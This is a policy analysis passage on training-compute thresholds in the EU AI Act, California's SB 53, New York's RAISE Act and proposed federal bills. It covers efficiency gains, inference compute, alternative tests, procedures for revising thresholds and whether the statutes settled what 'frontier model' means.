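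Whether a high count makes a law over-inclusive depends on the law's purpose. The EU's class is meant for models that match the most advanced ones, and it is very unlikely that 77 models all do. Epoch AI's list includes Aramco Metabrain, built by the Saudi oil company, at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, alongside much better-known models. Erben and colleagues thought that compute thresholds worked best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and that 10^25 already covered older models that probably posed no systemic risk.

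The California and New York laws are meant to prevent catastrophes, regardless of how a model ranks against others. Since training methods improve, a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2028 will probably be more capable than one trained with 10^26 in 2025. If the earlier model was dangerous enough to cover, so is the later one, unless society's defences have improved. On that view, if 81 models exceeded the threshold, all 81 would be worth watching, and the number would be a problem for the regulator's workload more than for the definition.

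### Better methods and smaller models

The improvement in methods that makes models above the line more capable does the same for models below it. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, cites an estimate that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 has been falling about fourfold a year. Cheaper computing explains part of that. If a dollar buys twice as many operations every 2.1 years, as Heim and Koessler assumed, prices account for a factor of 1.4 a year and better methods for the remaining 2.9. The compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability after t years is then

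F(t) = F(0) ÷ 2.9^t

where F(0) is what the first model at that level needed. GPT-4 came out in March 2023. If the trend has held, a developer could match it in December 2026 with about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, a twenty-fifth of the EU threshold.

Few people now worry about GPT-4. The calculation matters more for a dangerous ability that first appears in a model trained with 10^26 operations. About 26 months later, other developers could reproduce that ability with 10^25 operations, and their models would be far below the compute thresholds in California and New York. The estimate is rough, and it describes general capability, so a particular ability might spread faster or slower.

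Distillation can help smaller models match larger ones sooner, and the student's compute total usually leaves out the compute used to train its teacher. Burden and colleagues' tests of generality included a distilled DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters. It would have needed about 120 trillion training tokens to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so it almost certainly falls below it. Yet it scored higher than GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, each of which Epoch AI estimates was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The test gives a lot of credit for hard reasoning, which the small model had learned to imitate, so the result probably overstates its capability. Even so, the EU's presumption applies to the two models that scored lower on this test but not to the distilled model.

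Distillation requires a teacher model, which somebody must train first. A law that covers the teacher can require its developer to look for dangerous abilities before any student model acquires them. But the law gives no control over the student models, which may acquire the teacher's abilities without its safeguards.

### Computation after training

Training happens once, but a model uses inference compute every time it does a task. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before answering, and on hard problems it usually does better when it can write more of them. Inference compute therefore adds to what a model can do without increasing its training compute.

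Ord argues that this threatens the whole approach of regulating by training compute. Research on the trade-off suggests that ten times the inference often helps as much as three to ten times the training. Ord turns this into a rule of thumb, measured in powers of ten:

effective compute = training compute + 0.7 × increase in inference compute

Under the rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute matches one trained with about 10^26.8 FLOP (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8). That is about 6 × 10^26, which Ord rounds up to 10^27. The research behind the rule is imprecise, so the figure could be anywhere from 10^26 to 10^28. Even at the low end, the model would match one trained at California's threshold, despite using a hundredth of the training compute.

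Two things weaken the example. Many techniques reach a plateau where more inference stops helping, and Ord expected that getting past these plateaus would take a good deal of research. That research was moving fast, however, and OpenAI had already shown its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model. Extra inference also helps unevenly, with the largest gains on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and on tasks that take people a long time. A model might match a far larger one on a programming problem but gain little on a simple question. This unevenness is only limited reassurance for a regulator worried about cyberattacks, because an attacker can spend heavily on the one task that matters and save money on the rest.

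Ord was writing when the leading companies seemed to be getting little from larger pre-training runs. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 disappointed many people, although Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* argued that the race to scale up pre-training was not over. Inference has grown since. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while total computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. Those figures don't show how much of the extra capacity went into longer work on each task rather than more tasks.

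Thresholds would probably work better if developers spent the computation as part of training. A company can have a model reason at length, keep the best results and train the next model on them. Under the European Commission's guidelines, computation that produces private training data counts towards the 10^25 threshold, so the total would still include most of the computation used in this process.

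Computation at inference also makes it harder to check how much compute was used to train a model. Epoch AI declines to estimate the training compute of o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from their benchmark scores, because the scores partly reflect computation at inference. It thinks the smaller o1-mini was probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, although that model also beat GPT-4o on generality.

Ord sees a serious objection to adding inference to the total: existing thresholds regulate dangerous objects, while the new one would regulate dangerous uses. The same model would be above the threshold for a customer who let it run all night and below it for one who wanted a quick reply, and its developer could not know in advance which customers it would have. Ord suggests instead that a law cover every model above 10^26, and also any model above a lower figure, perhaps 10^24, whose developer had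 trained it to make good use of long inference. Ord acknowledges that this is more complicated and offers fewer bright lines. It would probably also cover many more models, now that reasoning models are common, and someone would have to judge what counts as "good use" of inference.

No law has tried either fix. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU's AI Act, President Biden's revoked executive order and a British code of practice, and found that none imposes a duty based on inference. The comparison omits California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, whose definitions count only training compute. The EU is somewhat better placed than the two states because its capability standard and the Commission's power to designate models can cover a model regardless of its training compute. California and New York have no such alternative, so their laws don't cover a model trained with less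 than 10^26 operations, however well it performs with more compute at inference.

Ansari notes that the large providers already record the tokens used in every request, including those used for reasoning, because they bill for them. A regulator could ask for those records, so measurement is not the main difficulty. The records would not cover people who run an openly released model on their own machines, and Ansari found no method of monitoring or control that would be adequate against a state determined to evade it.

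### The first model and the ones that follow

Hooker (2024), then head of Cohere For AI, an AI company's research arm, objects to the whole premise of compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that people overestimate how well they can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. Hooker therefore considers hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", a judgment that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes with approval. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a Cohere For AI policy primer based on the essay, suggests using other tests alongside compute, letting thresholds change, and defining more clearly how to count operations.

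Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended thresholds on the grounds that the leading language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, so new dangers would probably appear in those models first. Mertens and colleagues' results for frontier models support this, though their data stop in March 2025, when reasoning models were still fairly new. Ansari now calls the claim that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier". That goes too far if it means that compute no longer matters, but it is fair to say that nobody can infer a model's abilities from its total training compute.

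Hooker and the defenders of compute thresholds are partly answering different questions. One is which model will be the first to have a dangerous ability. Compute is a reasonable guide to that, because the first developer to get there usually has the most compute. The other is which models have the ability now, and compute becomes a worse guide to that every year as methods improve and models are trained on the outputs of stronger ones. Erben and colleagues ask the EU to decide which question its threshold is meant to address. A fixed threshold becomes less suited to both over time, because it would have to rise with the largest training runs to keep identifying the first model, and fall to keep covering every model with a given ability.

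Hooker's point about prediction weakens the case for compute thresholds less than it first appears to. If nobody knows what a larger training run will produce, that is a reason to test the largest models, as Senator Wiener argued in defending SB 1047. But then nobody can promise that models below the threshold are safe either, which was the complaint in Newsom's veto message.

### Other tests on the same models

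Lawmakers who don't want to rely on training compute have several other tests. The table applies them, as of December 2026, to three models from earlier sections: Heron, which trails its rivals but can help a novice make a nerve agent; Llama 3.1 405B, which newer models overtook long ago; and the hypothetical model that matches the world's best after only 7 × 10^24 FLOP of training.

| Test | Known before training? | Heron | Llama 3.1 405B | Efficient leader |
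|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 FLOP | Yes | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| At least a tenth of the largest training run | Only if rivals' figures are known | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Benchmark scores that match the best | No | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | No | Caught | Depends on the results | Depends on the results |
| Less than a year behind the best | No | Probably caught | Missed | Caught |
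| Developer's spending on AI | Yes | Depends on the developer | Caught, because of Meta | Depends on the developer |

A compute threshold can also be set relative to the largest training run to date, so that it rises as runs grow. Kumar and Manning estimate that a law covering models within a factor of ten of the largest run would take in a steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, which is close to the number Erben and colleagues thought a regulator could usefully concentrate on. The largest run on Epoch AI's list is Grok-3's, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which would put the threshold at 4.6 × 10^25, just above GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. A relative threshold keeps the number of covered models from growing as it would under a fixed one, but it still misses capable models trained with less compute. It also makes each developer's duties depend on figures that its rivals keep secret. Hacker and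 colleagues described a further problem, that the target moves, and one company could take several others out of the law's scope by training a much larger model.

**Benchmark scores** identify leading models that used relatively little training compute, regardless of how they gained their abilities. But the best model on one benchmark may not be the best on another. In September 2026, Epoch AI's general capability index put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first with 166 points to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, while on software engineering Claude led by 167 to 164. A score also depends on how much inference the testers allow, which is why DeepSeek-R1 did so badly in Hobbhahn and colleagues' ranking. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a comment in the German parliament's lobbying register, argued that benchmarks max out and get replaced too quickly to give companies legal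 certainty. It favoured compute "for now", with a capability test as an option.

**Dangerous-capability evaluations** test for the specific abilities that worry lawmakers, such as giving a novice real help with a weapon. They are the only test in the table aimed directly at what makes Heron a concern, and they could cover specialised models such as ESM3 that general benchmarks miss. But evaluators find only the abilities they think to look for, and a poor result may mean that they gave the model too little time or the wrong tools. As a legal definition, this test also has the circularity that Anderljung and colleagues saw in their own, so some easier measure has to come first.

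**Time behind the frontier.** *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, defines frontier AI in an appendix as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. It compares this with the definition used by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which covers a model that outperforms everything that has been widely available for at least twelve months. Heron probably qualifies, provided the models that beat it are all less than a year old. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, whose parameters anyone can download, might also qualify. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that it was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity, though qualifying would depend on its general abilities.

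Before training starts, a developer can know which scores its model has to beat, though not what its model will score. If training takes less than a year, every model that will have been available for a year when it ends is already on the market. Developers can't know the standard in advance under the EU's comparison with the "most advanced" models. As Brundage and colleagues point out, the weakness of the test based on year-old models is that it depends on the pace of progress. If progress stalled, this year's models would barely improve on last year's and very few would qualify, even though they would be no safer.

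A company knows its budget before it trains a model. A test of total AI spending, like the one Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested, would remove Ord's problem for the largest companies, though it could still miss a small firm with an efficient method. Brundage and colleagues observe that regulators use measures of computing, revenue and spending more often than measures of capability, because they are easier to administer and more predictable for companies.

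They don't think any single threshold is enough. A law could use several, with one for general capability and others for particular dangers, and cover any model that met at least one. It could also let officials with technical knowledge grant quick exemptions. A broad test would then do less harm, because the developer of a harmless model would not have to wait long for an exemption. The rebuttable presumption in the EU's Act is a start on such a system, but the Act doesn't require the Commission to decide quickly.

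## How each law can revise its own definition

An exemption corrects a definition for one model at a time, but lawmakers can also let somebody change the compute threshold itself. This restores some of the flexibility they gave up by choosing a number. In comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, an early version of the expert report Newsom had commissioned, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) of the Institute for Law & AI warned that exact numerical thresholds are especially likely to become obsolete. But updates create uncertainty, and an agency may lack the staff to do them well. They therefore recommended regular reviews, a set procedure for updates, and a body that understands the technology to make them.

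### Who can change the number

| Law | Who can change the compute figure | How |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can block |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Government Operations Agency | Yearly regulations, with a new board's approval |
| SB 53, earlier draft | Attorney general | Regulations |
| SB 53, as enacted | Legislature | New statute, after yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
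| RAISE Act, March 2026 | Legislature, and possibly a new state office | New statute |

Under Article 51(3), the European Commission "shall" amend the threshold "when necessary" so that it reflects the state of the art. It does this through delegated acts, which amend limited parts of an EU law under a power granted by that law. The Commission has a duty to make these changes, but it decides when they are necessary. The article gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of reasons for a change. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because it makes larger training runs affordable. The phrase "state of the art" is a further reason to raise it for as long as the leading developers' training runs keep growing.

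According to the European Commission's *Article 97* page, the Commission must consult experts from every member state before it adopts a delegated act. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. They can block the act but not rewrite it. The Commission's power to adopt these acts lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal. Either can also revoke the power at any time.

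The Commission can more easily change the threshold of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models, partly because that figure is only in its guidelines and does not bind anyone. It raised the figure tenfold between the draft of April 2025 and the final text of July, and neither Parliament nor the Council had a veto.

SB 1047 would have given California a similar power. According to LegiPlex's summary of the bill, the Government Operations Agency would have had to update the definition of a covered model by regulation by 1 January 2027 and every year after. An earlier draft of SB 53 let the attorney general update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. That power had been removed by September 2025, and the committee lists the removal among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". The Department of Technology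 instead advises the legislature each year. Although the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) credits the department with "broader regulatory authority" than New York's law offered, the department can only recommend changes to the definitions.

New York's legislature rewrote its definition faster than any of these procedures has worked, but only because the governor had made the rewrite a condition of signing. New York now has California's figures in its own statute, so a change in one state would not carry over to the other. It is unclear whether New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services could adjust the figures by regulation.

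### The review of 10^25

The EU's threshold for systemic-risk models has been up for revision since at least the summer of 2025. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that the Commission would brief member states on 18 September about its plans. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold, to ease the burden on their companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, also supported a revision. The Commission preferred to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law.

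An internal European Commission note from February 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and the criteria for systemic risk among the items to postpone, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update. By May, the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page described the threshold as "currently under review".

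The simplification package, which took effect in July 2026, gave the Commission two further delegated powers under the Act but did not change the 10^25 threshold. By early December, no draft delegated act to change it was publicly known. If the largest training runs kept growing fourfold a year, they grew about fivefold between the September 2025 briefing and early December 2026. Even if the Commission adopted an act at once, the objection period could keep it from taking effect until the spring or early summer of 2027.

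The same package dealt quickly with a different gap. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the package banned AI systems intended for making intimate images of people without their consent, and some systems that lack reasonable safeguards against this. Hacker and colleagues had used such image models as an example of a grave harm that the systemic-risk class misses. Because lawmakers prohibited these systems directly, they did not have to decide how capable or general the models were.

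### Advice to the California legislature

SB 53 specifies what each definition should cover when the Department of Technology reviews it (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*). "Frontier model" should apply to foundation models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", "frontier developer" to developers at that frontier, and "large frontier developer" to those that are "well-resourced".

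The first of these aims requires comparing models with one another, as the British government's 2023 definition did, although the statutory definition does not. It is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the act, which is about catastrophic risk. If the leading training runs reached 10^28 operations, the department might recommend a threshold of 10^27 to keep up with them. Under that threshold, the law would no longer cover a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, even if the model could still help someone build a biological weapon.

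The department must also consider how early a developer can know that the law covers it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the result. These criteria resemble the practical ones in the expert report, and they favour training compute and revenue over tests of the finished model. The department therefore has wide scope to recommend a new threshold but would find it harder to justify a different kind of test. It must also align its recommendations with any definition in federal law, as far as the act's purposes allow.

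The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invited public comment until 1 June 2026. The first report is due by 1 January 2027. The state's tracker, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed no report in August, and none was publicly known by early December.

Changing SB 53 after a yearly assessment requires the legislature to pass a bill and the governor to sign it. A bill passed in 2027 would ordinarily take effect at the start of 2028. At fourfold annual growth, the largest training runs would by then be more than twenty times the size they were when Newsom signed SB 53. Two law firms emphasized the assessment procedure when the law passed. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) called the law "designed to evolve", and BCLP's *From Veto to Victory* said that the yearly assessment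 would keep it current.

The department's evidence will also be uneven. Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy, but most of that evidence will come from companies above the threshold. The act only encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models, and it places no requirements on companies that have no frontier model. The state will therefore learn least about the models it would need to understand before lowering the threshold. For example, California learned about security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models from the federal government rather than through SB 53. The Carnegie Endowment noted in 2025 that DeepSeek's latest models fell below the threshold, although federal testers had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than comparable American models.

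California may change its law by another route first. In November 2026 the state's Government Operations Agency recommended baseline safety standards, mandatory independent testing and a power to order emergency shutdowns, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The announcement describes the baseline standards as applying to all AI companies. If the legislature enacted them that broadly, the definition of a frontier model would matter much less, because companies below the threshold would have duties too.

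### Aiming at ten to twenty models

The study by Erben and colleagues for the Joint Research Centre has the most detailed method for revising a compute threshold. They recommend raising the EU's figure from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year, although elsewhere in the study they lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body. Their framework amounts to roughly the following steps:

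1. Decide how many models the regulator can examine properly. They suggest the 10 to 20 most advanced.
2. Set the threshold high enough to still select about that many at the end of the review period. With training runs growing four- to fivefold a year, a six-month period means allowing for a doubling.
3. Compare the results with the evidence on risk. If evaluations keep finding that the covered models are harmless, raise the threshold.
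4. Publish a non-binding forecast of future thresholds, so that developers can plan.
5. When older capabilities spread to smaller models, use other legal tools, and lower the threshold only as a last resort.

The first step matters because the EU has few evaluators. Stan puts the EU's evaluation unit at 36 people. If the systemic-risk class contained the 77 models that Kumar and Manning forecast for the end of 2026, each person would have about two models to evaluate. With 15 models, there would be more than two people for each model. But when a threshold depends on staff numbers, a government that cuts its budget covers fewer models, even though the models are no safer.

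Erben and colleagues made their recommendation in 2025, so their method would give a higher figure now. The simplest way to estimate it is to assume 10^26 FLOP was right for mid-2025 and increase it four- to fivefold a year for eighteen months. Another is to follow their suggestion and set the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run's compute. Grok-3, the largest on Epoch AI's list at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, dates from February 2025, so its figure needs projecting forward at the same rate.

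A count of models avoids relying on a single run. In Kumar and Manning's forecast, the number of models falls from 77 above 10^25 to 24 above 10^26, a factor of about 3.2 for a tenfold increase in compute. If that pattern continues, the number of models above a threshold C is

N(C) = 24 × 3.2^(−log₁₀(C / 10^26))

which gives 20 models at 1.4 × 10^26 and 10 models at about 6 × 10^26.

| Method | Threshold for December 2026 (FLOP) |
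|---|---|
| 10^26 in mid-2025, plus growth | 8 × 10^26 to 1.1 × 10^27 |
| A tenth of the largest run, projected from Grok-3 | 6 × 10^26 to 8 × 10^26 |
| 10 to 20 models, from Kumar and Manning's forecast | 1.4 × 10^26 to 6 × 10^26 |

All of these estimates are rough. The first two assume that the leaders' runs kept growing at the old rate, which outsiders can't confirm, and the third extends a pattern beyond the range of the forecast. Still, the estimated threshold falls between 10^26 and 10^27, at least ten times the EU's present figure. It is also above California's, so the state's Department of Technology might reach a similar answer if it took "at the frontier" to mean the top 10 or 20 models.

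If the EU raised its threshold to 5 × 10^26, Llama 3.1 405B and the imaginary model Heron would both lose the presumption that they have high-impact capabilities. The Commission could still bring them into the class, but it would have to produce the evidence itself. California's law has no such fallback, so setting the figure too high would have worse consequences there.

### Certainty between revisions

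A revisable threshold should let developers plan around today's figure and let officials correct it later. How well this works depends on whether officials act, and in the EU they have so far left the figure alone. Each year, a fixed threshold covers more ordinary models and misses a growing number of capable ones, without anyone deciding that it should. In *California’s Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers*, the law firm Crowell quotes a forecast of more than 200 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2030. A company that benefits from either effect has a reason to prefer a slow review.

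Each revision also gives companies and governments another chance to lobby. France and Germany wanted a higher EU threshold, and both vote in the Council, which can object to any change the Commission adopts. California's legislature took away the attorney general's power to revise the definition when the bill's opponents complained. Erben and colleagues add that developers might time their training runs around a review, or choose what to disclose to influence the new threshold.

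Whether a threshold rises or falls matters to developers near it. A developer planning a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP in the EU prepares for the full duties. If the threshold rises to 5 × 10^26 during training, the developer has spent some money on compliance that it may not have needed. A developer planning a run of 9 × 10^25 operations in California has no reason to prepare. If the legislature lowered the threshold to 5 × 10^25 halfway through the run, the developer could face duties that would have been easier to meet from the start. Erben and colleagues estimate that a typical run takes two to six months, so a few months' notice would cover most such cases. The objection period for a delegated act gives about that much notice, and a Californian statute usually gives more.

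Lawmakers could avoid both lobbying and surprise by writing a schedule into the law, such as a threshold that rises fourfold every year. Developers would know the figure years ahead. But a schedule starting at 10^26 would reach 6.4 × 10^27 after three years, and if the compute used in the largest training runs had only doubled each year, the law might cover hardly any developers.

Both EU and American law limit how much a legislature may delegate. In the EU, the Commission may change only non-essential elements of a law by delegated act. There is a good case that the AI Act's threshold is non-essential, even though it helps decide which companies face heavy duties, because it only creates a presumption. The legislature defined the class by high-impact capabilities, and Article 51(3) does not let the Commission change that definition. American courts generally accept delegation if the legislature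 settles the basic policy and gives the agency enough guidance. SB 53's instructions on what each definition is for would probably have given the attorney general enough guidance to revise the definitions. The committee did not mention a constitutional problem when it explained why that power was dropped.

Changing the compute threshold can't correct the weaknesses of compute as a measure. Any threshold low enough to cover both Heron and the hypothetical model that matches the world's best with 7 × 10^24 FLOP would also cover a great many ordinary models. Article 51(3) also lets the Commission "supplement benchmarks and indicators", which is more useful here. The Commission could use this power to give official standing to a capability score like the one Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed, and to update the reference model as the leading models improve. Developers of models below 10^25 FLOP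 would then have a published standard to measure a finished model against. California's legislature would have to pass a new law to do the same.

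## Whether the laws settled what the terms mean

Lawmakers who write a revision procedure into a definition expect it to change. Even so, a provisional definition can end an argument for a while. If everyone concerned now means by "frontier model" what California's law means, nobody needs to dispute the term until the legislature amends it. The case that this has happened runs as follows:

1. Closure is the end of dispute, among the groups concerned, about what a thing is.
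2. A statute fixes the meaning of a term for the people it binds.
3. Other groups then adopt the same meaning.
4. The laws therefore brought about closure.

Pinch and Bijker used the concept of closure to explain how people came to agree about bicycles. Applying it to AI statutes is an inference from their work.

### How far 10^26 travelled

The best evidence that other groups adopt a legal meaning is the spread of one figure, 10^26 operations. It began as a stopgap in President Biden's executive order, but by the time President Trump revoked the order it was in other texts, including a Senate bill, ETO AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes another bill that followed in 2025. In July 2026 the figure appeared in U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER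 Act* (2026), a bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat.

| Text | Name of the category | Conditions besides 10^26 operations | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2023 | Dual-use foundation model | None in the interim rule | Revoked |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Covered model | Over $100 million in compute | Vetoed |
| Senate bill, 2024 | Covered frontier AI model | General-purpose, or designed for fields such as biology or cyber; available to US users | Not enacted |
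| Bill of 2025 | Advanced AI system | None | Not enacted |
| SB 53, 2025 | Frontier model | Broad data, general design, adaptable | Law |
| RAISE Act, amended 2026 | Frontier model | Same as SB 53 | Law from 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Frontier model | Same, and used in interstate or foreign commerce | Revised in November |

New York rewrote its law to match California's. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a federal draft, the Great American AI Act, closely resembled both laws and an Illinois bill then awaiting signature.

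The number has had five names, though, and the names don't all cover the same models. Suppose a company trains a protein model with 2 × 10^26 operations and offers it to American users. The 2024 Senate bill would have covered it as a model designed for biology, and the 2025 bill because its definition depended only on compute. In California and New York it is not a frontier model, because its developer did not design it for general output. The EU uses a different number and a different name.

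Lawmakers may also copy a number for reasons that have little to do with agreeing on what it means. If the definitions match, a company that complies in California can comply in New York more easily. Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern in definitions of "AI model" and "AI system". Most of the legal and standards definitions they collected descend from documents by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and copying the wording also copied its ambiguities.

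There is little sign that the legal definitions have been adopted outside the legislatures. The Frontier Model Forum, Brundage and colleagues and the British government all define "frontier" by comparing models with one another. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five, which readers can understand without knowing any compute threshold.

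Suppose again that a model matches the world's best after only 7 × 10^24 FLOP of training. Engineers and journalists would call it a frontier model when it came out, but a lawyer would tell its developer that it isn't one under California law. Both would be right, and neither would need to persuade the other, because they would be using the term in different senses.

### What a statute fixes

A statutory definition ordinarily governs only the statute that contains it. The FRONTIER Act's definitions, for example, open with "In this Act". In *Nix v. Hedden* (1893), the US Supreme Court held that tomatoes were vegetables under a tariff law because people called them vegetables in ordinary speech. The decision settled who owed the duty, but botanists continued to classify the tomato as a fruit.

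A statutory definition may still leave part of a term's meaning open. The FRONTIER Act gives "artificial intelligence model" the meaning it has in a 2020 federal law, but that law defines artificial intelligence as a kind of "machine-based system" and does not define a model separately. SB 53 also defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system". Sun and colleagues would distinguish a model, which consists of trained parameters and their architecture, from a system, which adds other components, including an interface.

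The distinction between a model and a system affects who counts as having modified a model. Under the proposal by Sun and colleagues, a company that connects a trained model to a web browser has built a system around an unchanged model. If a model is itself a system, the company has arguably modified the model. The survey found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of models, and those 43 divide roughly into two groups. Some define a model as the product of training, while others define it as a representation of something outside it, which doesn't describe a chatbot well.

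Two laws can also use nearly the same sentence to count different operations. SB 53 counts the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other "material modifications". The FRONTIER Act replaces the last item with "substantial modification", which it defines elsewhere as a significant change in how a frontier model is *deployed*, such as releasing its parameters. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and later adds 4 × 10^25 of ordinary next-token training. Under SB 53 the total is 1.2 × 10^26, so the model is a frontier model. Under the federal bill, the developer could argue that the total is still 8 × 10^25 because the extra training was not fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or a change in deployment. This argument depends on the change from "material" to "substantial", and a court might well reject it.

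### Three federal proposals

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three serious proposals on frontier AI were before Congress in early December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes the first of them as covering "the most advanced" models. The July text contains no such comparison. It adopts California's definition of a frontier model almost in full but defines a "large frontier developer" quite differently. California uses a threshold of $500 million in revenue for the previous year. The FRONTIER Act requires both more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over the past 36 months.

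A university with $3 billion in annual revenue that trains one frontier model for $120 million and spends little else on AI would be a large frontier developer in California but not under the federal bill. A laboratory that earns $100 million a year and has spent $2 billion on AI over three years would be one under the federal bill but not in California. Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, so a company might have to work with both meanings.

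The federal bill also has a top tier of "very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. Independent organisations licensed by the government would assess these developers' safety practices. Each tier carries the duties of the tiers below it, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan. As the Future of Privacy Forum points out, the Great American AI Act draft had required a company to have more than $50 million in revenue to count as a frontier developer, so a start-up with $20 million in revenue would have had none of a frontier developer's duties, even if it had the best model in the world.

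The SAFE AI Act, from Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, also concerns "frontier models". Jacobs promises in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) that the bill is "built to adapt as the technology changes". It would let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow, or the "inputs to the development of frontier models". Training compute is one of those inputs, so the government could restrict it under the bill, whereas existing laws use it only to decide which developers have duties.

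Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. In his announcement, reprinted by Targeted News Service, Schiff describes the bill's subject as the "most advanced" and "most dangerous" AI development. He combines the two definitions that circulated in 2023, much as the Gradient Institute did then. But a model can be dangerous without being advanced, like Heron, the imaginary model that trails its rivals but can help a novice make a nerve agent. Schiff's wording shows that a legislator can still treat the two properties as one, at least in an announcement if not in a statutory definition, three years after Anderljung and colleagues and the British government separated them.

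Hashim and colleagues compare the proposals on testing, licensing, liability and the pace of development, but never discuss what counts as a frontier model. This may be because the companies everyone has in mind would qualify under any of the definitions, so the choice of definition doesn't affect the debate. Specialists may instead now take the term for granted, which would suggest that its meaning is settled, but the first explanation is simpler.

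### A new official name

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order did not change the legal definition. In official usage, the new term therefore covers everything the old one did, including spam filters.

Six days earlier, lawmakers had unveiled a bill to ban artificial superintelligence permanently and create a cabinet department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). They were presumably using the word in its usual sense, AI far more capable than any person, and did not mean every product that the order renamed.

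Unlike California, which gave a familiar term a new meaning, the order replaced the term without changing its meaning or anyone's legal duties. It has had some effect on vocabulary, since Hashim and colleagues refer to the "White House SI Force". But in the same sentence they report that this body set a deadline for "frontier developers", so the new name hasn't displaced the old one.

### Announcing a solution, or changing the question

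Pinch and Bijker's example of rhetorical closure is an 1880 advertisement for the Facile, a slightly lower version of the high-wheeled bicycle. It promised "almost absolute safety", although engineers knew that the rider still sat high and too far forward. The safety problem would have been closed if cyclists had believed the advertisement, whether or not they could brake safely.

The "Super Intelligence" order doesn't fit this description, because it doesn't claim to have solved anything. The word "frontier" in the state laws fits better. It suggests the leading edge, but the laws attach it to a fixed number that ordinary models will eventually pass. A voter who hears that the state regulates frontier models may reasonably assume it regulates the best or most dangerous ones. Newsom was worried about this kind of closure when he warned of a "false sense of security."

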